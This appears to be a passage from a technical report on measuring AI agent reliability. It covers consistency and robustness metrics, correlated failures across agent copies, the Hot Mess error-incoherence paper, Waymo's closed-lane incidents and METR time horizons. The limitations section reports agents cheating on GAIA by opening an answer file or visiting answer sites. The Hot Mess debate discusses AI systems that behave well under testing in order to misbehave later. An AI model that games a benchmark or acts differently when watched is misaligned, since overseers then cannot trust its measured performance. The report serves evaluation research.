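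### Outcome consistency and its flaws

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that gives credit for repeated failure as well as repeated success. Each task has an observed success rate p, the share of runs that succeeded. The variance, p(1 − p), is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one disagrees and 0.04 if the split is three to two.

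The study's first version used a different formula. It estimated the variance with the usual small-sample adjustment, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for K runs, and divided the result by p(1 − p). When five runs are not unanimous, this ratio is always 1.25, so the score came out as −0.25 and the software set it to 0. A task with four successes out of five therefore counted as no more consistent than one with three. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page from March 2026, still gives this formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the current results, explains the correction.

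The corrected measure still depends partly on accuracy, although it was meant to be independent of it. By Jensen's inequality, an agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.64 at 90%, so an accurate agent gets much of its score automatically, as does a very inaccurate one. On the tracker, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with 66.5% accuracy scores 0.69.

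The score is also too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly. The chance of a unanimous result is 2/32, of a four-to-one split 10/32 and of a three-to-two split 20/32, so the expected score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04)/32 = 0.2. In general, the expected score from K runs is C + (1 − C)/K, where C is the true consistency. Solving for C gives a corrected score for five runs of (5 × score − 1)/4.

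Both flaws can be fixed. If C is outcome consistency and a is accuracy, 1 − C is proportional to the average variance between runs of the same task, and 1 − (2a − 1)² is proportional, by the same factor, to the total variance. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between runs. After the correction for five runs, this share is about 45% for the tracker's agent with 16.7% accuracy and a published consistency of 0.80, and about 24% for an agent with 79.0% accuracy and a published consistency of 0.87. The published scores make these two agents look much more alike than they are.

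### Comparing actions and resources

Two successful runs may still take different actions, which matters to anyone who has to audit or undo what the agent did. Rabanser and colleagues compare actions between runs in two ways.

One looks at the mix of actions and ignores their order. For each run, count how often each type of action occurs and turn the counts into shares, P for one run and Q for another. Let M be the average of P and Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

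JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where the sums run over the types of action. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs.

The other way takes order into account. The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives the order score. If one run reads a file, edits it and tests it, and another tests, reads and edits, the mixes are identical, so the mix score is 1. The edit distance is 2, because moving the test takes one deletion and one insertion, so the order score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

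The paper's formula for the mix score uses the divergence, while Princeton's methodology page uses its square root. For example, if one run has two reads, an edit and a test, and another has a read, two edits and a test, the divergence is 0.06. The score is then 0.94 with the paper's formula but 0.75 with the square root. The methodology page also compares only successful runs, a restriction that the paper's formula does not include.

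Resource consistency covers resources such as cost, time and the number of calls to the model. For each one, the researchers calculate the coefficient of variation over repeated runs. They then average these coefficients and take exp(−average), so runs with no variation score 1. Five runs that cost $1, $1, $1, $1 and $6 have a mean of $2 and a standard deviation of $2, which gives a coefficient of 1 and a score of 0.37. Averaging the coefficients can hide large swings in one resource when another is steady.

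### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code. In the other, the airline part of τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the supplier allowed it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults.

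The team also tested robustness, meaning how much accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. Each score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. There were three kinds of change:

- Faults. The test software made 20% of tool calls go wrong at first, for example with a timeout or a server error.
- Formats. Tools returned the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or used different names for their inputs.
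- Wording. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations, but kept the meaning.

The current tracker covers the newest models in the final paper: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or any later model. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
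|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed wording | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The team concludes that outcome consistency remains low. The four agents with accuracy above 74% all score at least 0.81, which is a good deal better than the middle of the table, although their high accuracy accounts for part of it. According to Princeton, the newest models made small gains in reliability on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced. (Reliability here is the average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' stated confidence. Calibration improved, and rule violations, which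 the team scores separately, became rarer.)

Every agent scores higher on consistency for the mix of its actions than for their order. The team calls this a "what but not when" pattern and sees it as a sign of unstable planning. However, part of the gap is mathematically inevitable. Two runs with different mixes of actions must also differ in sequence, and under the paper's formulas the order score can never exceed the mix score. A fair test would compare the observed gap with the gap produced by randomly shuffling the actions.

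Agents were generally less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench, especially in their use of resources. This is expected because web pages change and open questions allow more routes to an answer. On GAIA's harder questions, most models also became less consistent in their use of resources, and Gemini models and many Claude models took many more actions. For most models, outcome consistency rose or fell steadily with difficulty, although one might expect it to be lowest on questions of medium difficulty, where success is least certain.

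Most models scored close to the maximum on the fault and format tests, but the fault test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. With 20% of calls failing initially, the agent gets an error in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An overseer can therefore learn little from high scores on this test about how an agent would handle a service that is down for an hour.

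Rewording the instructions made more difference. The newest models mostly kept their accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The team suggests that τ-bench leaves less room for misunderstanding because it allows only a few actions. The scores probably exaggerate the problem slightly, because accuracy varies between sets of runs anyway and scores are capped at 1, so lucky runs with the new wording cannot make up for unlucky ones.

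#### Smaller models

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones from the same supplier, or more so. The proposed explanation is that a larger model knows more ways to solve a task and so varies more between them, but the study did not test this. Another possible explanation is that small models fail more often, and repeated failure counts as consistency. Repeated failure cannot explain why some weak agents are also consistent in their actions and resource use. One agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.75 for the order of its actions and 0.79 for resource use, both near the top of the table. But if only successful runs count towards the action scores, a weak agent's action scores come from easy tasks, which probably take fewer steps and leave less room for variation.

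In coding, by contrast, the larger of two models was more consistent. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2, with 123 billion parameters, solved 63.5% of tasks on average and 49.1% in every one of five attempts, a ratio of 0.77. For DeepSWE-preview, with 32 billion parameters, the ratio was 0.45. The two models used different harnesses, so size may not explain the difference. A fair comparison would give a small and a large model tasks on which both succeed equally often.

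#### Limitations

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one harness each, are a narrow basis for general conclusions. They also note that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Reasoning models, unlike the others, ran with random sampling, which complicates comparisons. They were still more reliable overall, so the study may understate their advantage.

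The τ-bench results are also coarse, since each of the 26 tasks is worth almost 4% of the score. On GAIA, agents could cheat by opening a file that contained the correct answers, and some went to websites that host the answers. The team blocked these routes for the final version and fixed several faults in the test software, including one that had made every task with an Excel file fail.

### Newer models

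*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs per task by agents built on later models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Depending on the model, the agent passed some runs and failed others on between 27% and 42% of tasks. Across all five agents, there were 180 cases in which an agent passed a task on its first run, and in 68 of them it failed at least one later run. The Fable 5.1 agent passed 43 tasks on its first run and failed 21 of those at least once in later runs.

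These models were still inconsistent between runs, at least on difficult tasks. Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol varied less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both differences could have been due to chance. The runs came from a public leaderboard, where each entrant chooses its own harness and settings. On a benchmark of long professional tasks, however, Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5.

Measured consistency can vary between test campaigns. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the professional tasks in two separate campaigns, each with five runs per task. In one campaign, 25% of 87 tasks had outcomes that varied between pass, partial credit and fail. In the other, which used 50 of the same tasks, 46% did. At a rate of 25%, about 13 of the 50 tasks would have varied, but 23 did. That gap seems large for luck alone, although the 50 tasks were not selected purely at random.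 An overseer who tests an agent once with five runs per task should treat the resulting consistency score as a rough estimate.

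## Random failures and systematic failures

An agent that makes the same mistake in every run is perfectly consistent, which is the main objection to valuing consistency for its own sake. The objection is stronger when a company runs many copies of one agent, because the copies share a model, instructions and tools, so a single flaw can make them all fail together.

A systematic failure recurs whenever an agent repeats the task under the same conditions, while a random failure appears in only some runs. The classification depends partly on what the overseer knows. A failure that occurs in one run out of ten may look random until someone discovers that it occurs whenever a particular server is slow, and is therefore systematic.

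### A thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each process one batch of invoices a day, and each has a 1% chance of getting its batch wrong. If the copies fail independently, about 10 fail on an average day. Between 4 and 16 fail on about 96% of days, and a day with no failures happens about once in 23,000 days.

Now suppose the failures share one cause, such as a date format that every copy misreads and that appears on one day in 100. All 1,000 copies fail on that day, and none fail on the other 99. The mean is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 failures a day.

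Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If n copies each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies, then

variance of the number of failures = n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between two copies | Mean failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between copies' failures more than triples the standard deviation, but it would be very hard to notice by comparing two copies. Independent failures average out as the number of copies grows, but with this correlation the standard deviation remains at least about as large as the mean, however many copies there are.

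Whether simultaneous failures are worse than scattered ones depends on the work they cause. Staff who can repair 25 batches a day will almost always keep up with independent failures, but 1,000 failures at once would take them 40 days. On the other hand, 1,000 identical errors are hard to miss, while ten unrelated errors a day among 1,000 batches could go unnoticed for months. One script may also be able to correct all the identical errors.

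### What repetition can catch

An overseer can look for random failures by running the same task again. The table gives the share of wrong results that get through if an agent fails 1% of the time. It assumes the worst case, in which all wrong runs give the same wrong answer.

| Method | Random failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1% | 1% |
| Majority vote of three runs | 0.03% | 1% |
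| Two runs, with a person checking any disagreement | 0.01% | 1% |

The third method sends only 2% of tasks to a person when failures are random, and none when they are shared, because the runs then never disagree. That agreement may give the overseer false confidence. If 0.2 percentage points of the 1% error rate come from a shared cause, no amount of voting will bring it below 0.2%.

Voting also lowers accuracy on tasks where the agent is usually wrong. If it is right in 40% of runs, a majority vote over three runs is right only 35% of the time. And voting works only when an overseer can compare the results before they take effect, so it doesn't help if each run sends the customer a different email.

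A tester who tries the condition that triggers a systematic failure will see the failure on the first attempt, whereas it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a random failure with a 1% rate. The tester can then reproduce the systematic failure and check that a repair works. The difficulty is finding the condition, because even ten thousand runs on invoices with familiar date formats would not show whether the agent fails on an unfamiliar one.

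Making an agent more consistent can turn random failures into systematic ones. Suppose each of an agent's tasks has an instruction with two possible readings. The agent picks the right reading in 70% of runs on half of the tasks and in 40% of runs on the other half, so its average success rate is 55%. If a developer makes it always choose the reading it used to pick more often, it will succeed every time on the first half and never on the second. The agent is then perfectly consistent, but its average success rate falls to 50%.

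### The Hot Mess of AI

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of AI models' error is random. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and tests an idea from one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He observed that people who fear a superintelligent AI pursuing the wrong goal assume it would behave very coherently, but humans are intelligent and still often inconsistent and self-defeating.

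The method adapts a standard result from statistics. If X is the result of a run and y is the right result, the average squared error has two parts:

E[(X − y)²] = (E[X] − y)² + Var(X)

A model's error can be split into squared bias, which measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance between runs. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 means all of its error comes from variation between runs.

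For coding tasks, the researchers scored each unit test (an automatic check of one part of the code) as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence equals p. An agent that passes every test 99% of the time therefore scores 0.99, and one that never passes scores 0. The ratio describes the kind of error, not how often errors occur. It distinguishes the two agents with 90% success in the earlier comparison of pass@k and pass^k. E, whose failures are random, scores 0.9, and F, which always fails on the same tasks, scores 0.

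For multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability for each option, and the researchers used a version of the split for probabilities:

error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. y puts all the probability on the correct answer, f is the model's distribution in one run, and f̄ is an average over runs, computed by averaging the log probabilities and rescaling. The first term is analogous to squared bias and the second to variance. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

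The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Some also fixed software issues from SWE-Bench. Unless otherwise noted, the researchers took at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the measured variance came from these changes and would not appear if a user repeated the same request.

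#### Longer reasoning and more actions

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and, in coding, with the number of actions. The researchers sorted questions by average reasoning length and found the increase in every model family, although its size differed. O3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence on coding tasks and had the steepest rise. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so the researchers converted the answers into numerical vectors and found that these also varied more when the model reasoned for longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer to a question about disconnection in nearly every sample.

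Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On some questions, short arguments may support only one answer while long arguments can support several.

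#### Larger models, more thinking and averaging

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a greater share of the remaining error was random.

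Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally long and short attempts.

Averaging answers had a clearer effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias did not change. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging ten answers would cut the total error by 45%, and only 9% of the remaining error would be random. Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for agents acting in the world, because it is usually impossible to reset the world between attempts. They also cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as models improve, which would make a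 second model less useful as a check on the first.

### Whether random errors say anything about goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the experiments don't support this. In his example, a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) close to 1, even though it rarely failed. Such a system could still work competently against its users.

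Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure concerns what failures look like when they happen, and that such a system would be better to face because its bad behaviour would be less consistent across copies and over time. The team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term and revised its blog post about the paper. Sohl-Dickstein also apologised that parts of the original post were sloppy.

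They also disagreed about model size. RobertM argued that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller ones'. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. But one of those two is the optimiser experiment and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence, so neither is strong evidence about agents. In their revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent, which is fair.

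Imran, a commenter on RobertM's post, considered even the main finding trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on complex tasks, so the share of error due to mistakes is bound to rise. But the rise with length was not inevitable, because mistakes are not always random. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias. In the coding measure, an agent that never passes a test because the task is too hard has an error-incoherence of 0.

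The same point weakens the paper's conclusion about goals. Bias on an exam question usually reflects a misconception or a lack of skill, so a low share of bias is poor evidence that a model has no unwanted goal. RobertM adds that the paper ignores AI systems that behave well under testing so that they can misbehave later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would consistently produce an unwanted outcome and would show up as bias. But it would show up only if the test included the conditions in which the system misbehaves. Thirty samples taken while it is behaving well would not reveal the problem, and the same is true of any systematic failure that occurs only outside the test conditions.

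Hägele and colleagues themselves identify a source of bias that would remain as models improve. If developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, variance and other errors may shrink as the model improves, leaving the flawed objective, which every copy would share, as the main source of error.

The finding about length is useful to an overseer whatever it implies about goals. It suggests that comparing repeated attempts would expose a larger share of the errors on long tasks, where checking takes the most effort. But the models tested were more than a year old by late 2026, so anyone deploying a newer agent would need to repeat the measurement.

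### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the same driving software on a whole fleet. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites the company's figure that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet on 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

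Waymo itself reported a shared cause for similar incidents in the spring. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes five cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 19 April and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect, but only a few entered a closure on any one day because the defect led them to do so only in certain circumstances.

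Less is known about the cause in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The resulting recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars, which suggests a fault in their shared software. But *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo attributed the incidents only to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy. Nobody has shown publicly that the fault was the same as in the spring.

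Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV saw a recurring problem that had persisted despite the corrective actions taken after May. The DMV's view is more plausible, because three cars in one closure are hard to explain as independent failures. We would also need to know how many Waymo cars handled the same closures correctly to tell whether the fault occurs every time or only sometimes.

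An operator can repair a systematic failure quickly, but the repair can easily be inadequate. After a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. In June, it also updated every driverless car within two weeks to fix the construction-zone defect, but cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn.

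The behaviour of Waymo's cars around school buses is another example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

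Nobody was hurt in the freeway closure incidents, and the ban may move some passengers into cars with human drivers, who crash more often on average. The argument for the ban is that road workers faced a specific, repeated danger that the average crash rate did not show. Because the incidents happened in a recognisable setting, the DMV could leave Waymo's city service running and ban its cars only from freeways, until the company proves that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. If the same number of dangerous errors had occurred at random on all kinds of road, the DMV could only have accepted them or stopped the whole service.

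## How the risk of failure changes as a task gets longer

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail, so an overseer deciding how much work to hand over at once needs to know how quickly the risk grows. Engineers use survival analysis to answer the same question about pumps and light bulbs.

The survival curve S(t) is the probability that a component still works at time t. The hazard rate is the chance that it fails in the next moment, given that it still works. If 10 of 100 pumps fail in the first month and 9 of the remaining 90 fail in the second, the hazard is constant at 10% a month, although fewer pumps fail in the second month. In continuous time, the hazard is −S′(t)/S(t). It falls over time for products with manufacturing faults, which tend to break early, and rises for parts that wear out.

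The mean time to failure is the area under the survival curve, S(t). With a constant hazard λ, S(t) = e^(−λt) and the mean is 1/λ, but only 37% of components last that long. The mean is therefore a poor guide to how long a component can go unchecked.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, measured hazards directly. In 84,540 runs, agents built on eight language models chose at each of 20 steps between a small reward, which ended the run, and waiting for a larger one. Agents took the small reward at the outset in about 6% of runs and waited to the end in 82%, so the average hazard in the later steps was only about 0.7% per step. The hazard could have fallen because the impatient agents had already dropped out, rather than because agents became more patient as they waited. The runs mixed models and personas (some agents had instructions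 to act as a child who craved the reward), and two of the models were especially prone to giving in early. The evidence on real tasks has the same ambiguity.

### METR's time horizon

Most of that evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on tasks the agent completes.

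METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length t. Agents then attempt each task several times (about eight in the original study, six in later practice). Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p, as METR (2026) sets out in a research note:

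horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The original 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, ranged from one second to 30 hours. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

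#### Horizons in late 2026

By 2026, the best models could do nearly all the tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page then had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

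METR's November analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

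Horizons on everyday work appear to be much shorter. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on METR's scale in September 2026. It finds that the estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts their horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

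Naam's comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a general index of AI capability rather than measured by METR. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If impossible tasks limited an agent to 85% success even on very short tasks, its success rate could fall only five percentage points before dropping below 80%.

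### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's original results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. This would be true if a task were a long chain of steps that all had to succeed, and the agent could not recover from mistakes.

If the hazard is constant, succeeding at a two-hour task is like succeeding at two one-hour tasks in a row, so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent then has a half-life T, like a radioactive isotope, and its success rate at length t is 2^(−t/T). The half-life is the 50% horizon. To find the horizon at another success rate p, set 2^(−t/T) = p and take logarithms:

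horizon at p = T × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is thus 0.32 times the half-life, the 90% horizon 0.15 times and the 99% horizon 0.0145 times. An agent with a half-life of five hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 97 minutes, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes.

Under the model, the 99% horizon is 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% success at a given task length about three and a half years after they reach 50%. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports for leading models, the wait would be two years. These estimates give some support to the view that capability gains will eventually make unreliability a minor problem, but they depend on the hazard being constant.

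Ord noticed that human success falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord calculates that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but this appears to be a slip. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, which leaves about 0.4%, so the discrepancy is even larger than he thought. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

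### Why high reliability is hard to forecast

The half-life model and METR's log-logistic curve can give the same 50% horizon but very different success rates at other task lengths. The table compares them for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 97 minutes | 46 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 6% |
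| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 75 minutes | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 20% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 53 minutes | 19 minutes | 58 seconds | 25% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 seconds | 30% |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three, and the 99% horizons by a factor of 30. A flatter curve is worse for an overseer who needs near-certainty on short tasks but better for one who will accept a few successes on very long tasks.

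Slopes in this range occur in practice. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data and found a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and a slope of 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon was about 11 hours and the slope 0.61. For the much older o3, they were about 3 hours and 0.90. Extending these curves gives a 99% horizon of 20 seconds for Opus 4.6 and 70 seconds for o3. The newer model is unlikely to be less reliable on short tasks. More likely, a few unexpected failures flattened its curve, and the extrapolation magnified their effect.

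METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would be sensitive to broken tasks. If 1% of tasks had a faulty scoring script, an agent could not reach 99% at any length. Kwa and colleagues said they could not confidently measure horizons even at 95%.

The shape of the curve is also in doubt in the range where METR has plenty of data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) allows a curved relationship between human time and difficulty instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The paper's curves predicted held-out results better than METR's, mostly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.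 Giving all models the same slope also worked better than fitting a slope for each, and would remove the odd reversal between o3 and Opus 4.6.

Errors in human completion times add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in all of these variations. METR's data are therefore a much better guide to the rate of progress than to how long a task an overseer can trust an agent with.

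An 80% horizon can also refer to either success on a typical task of a given length or average success over all tasks of that length (Moss 2026, summarised by Zhao). If an agent always fails on a quarter of two-hour tasks and succeeds 95% of the time on the rest, it is 95% reliable on a typical two-hour task, but its average is 71%. Moss found that the 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten between the two measures. The average is the relevant figure unless an overseer can tell in advance which tasks are unsuitable for the agent.

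### Whether the hazard falls during a task

If success declines more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, one explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Perhaps early decisions are riskier, and an agent that has understood the problem and chosen a good plan usually finishes.

In early 2026, two analyses supported this idea. According to Zhao, Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, which engineers use when the hazard changes over time. The survival curve is S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord then abandoned his earlier hypothesis and concluded that AI agents' hazard rates systematically decline during a task.

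But METR's curve compares different tasks rather than following one task from start to finish, and a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk, and that these risks never change. The agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Most of the successes on longer tasks are on the easy kind, so each added hour lowers the success rate by less. If all tasks were treated as alike, the hazard would appear to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

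Zhao proved that the problem is general. Any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. It could also come from tasks whose hazards rise. In Zhao's model, each task has a difficulty Z, and the agent's chance of success is

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

The exponent k describes how the hazard changes within a task. It is interpreted in the same way as κ, but excludes the effect of differences between tasks. A log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any k of at least β, given a suitable spread of task difficulties. At a slope of 0.8, the hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and data from more tasks of the same kind would not show which.

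### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice helps to separate the explanations, because both runs face the same difficulty. If runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance that one does:

exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

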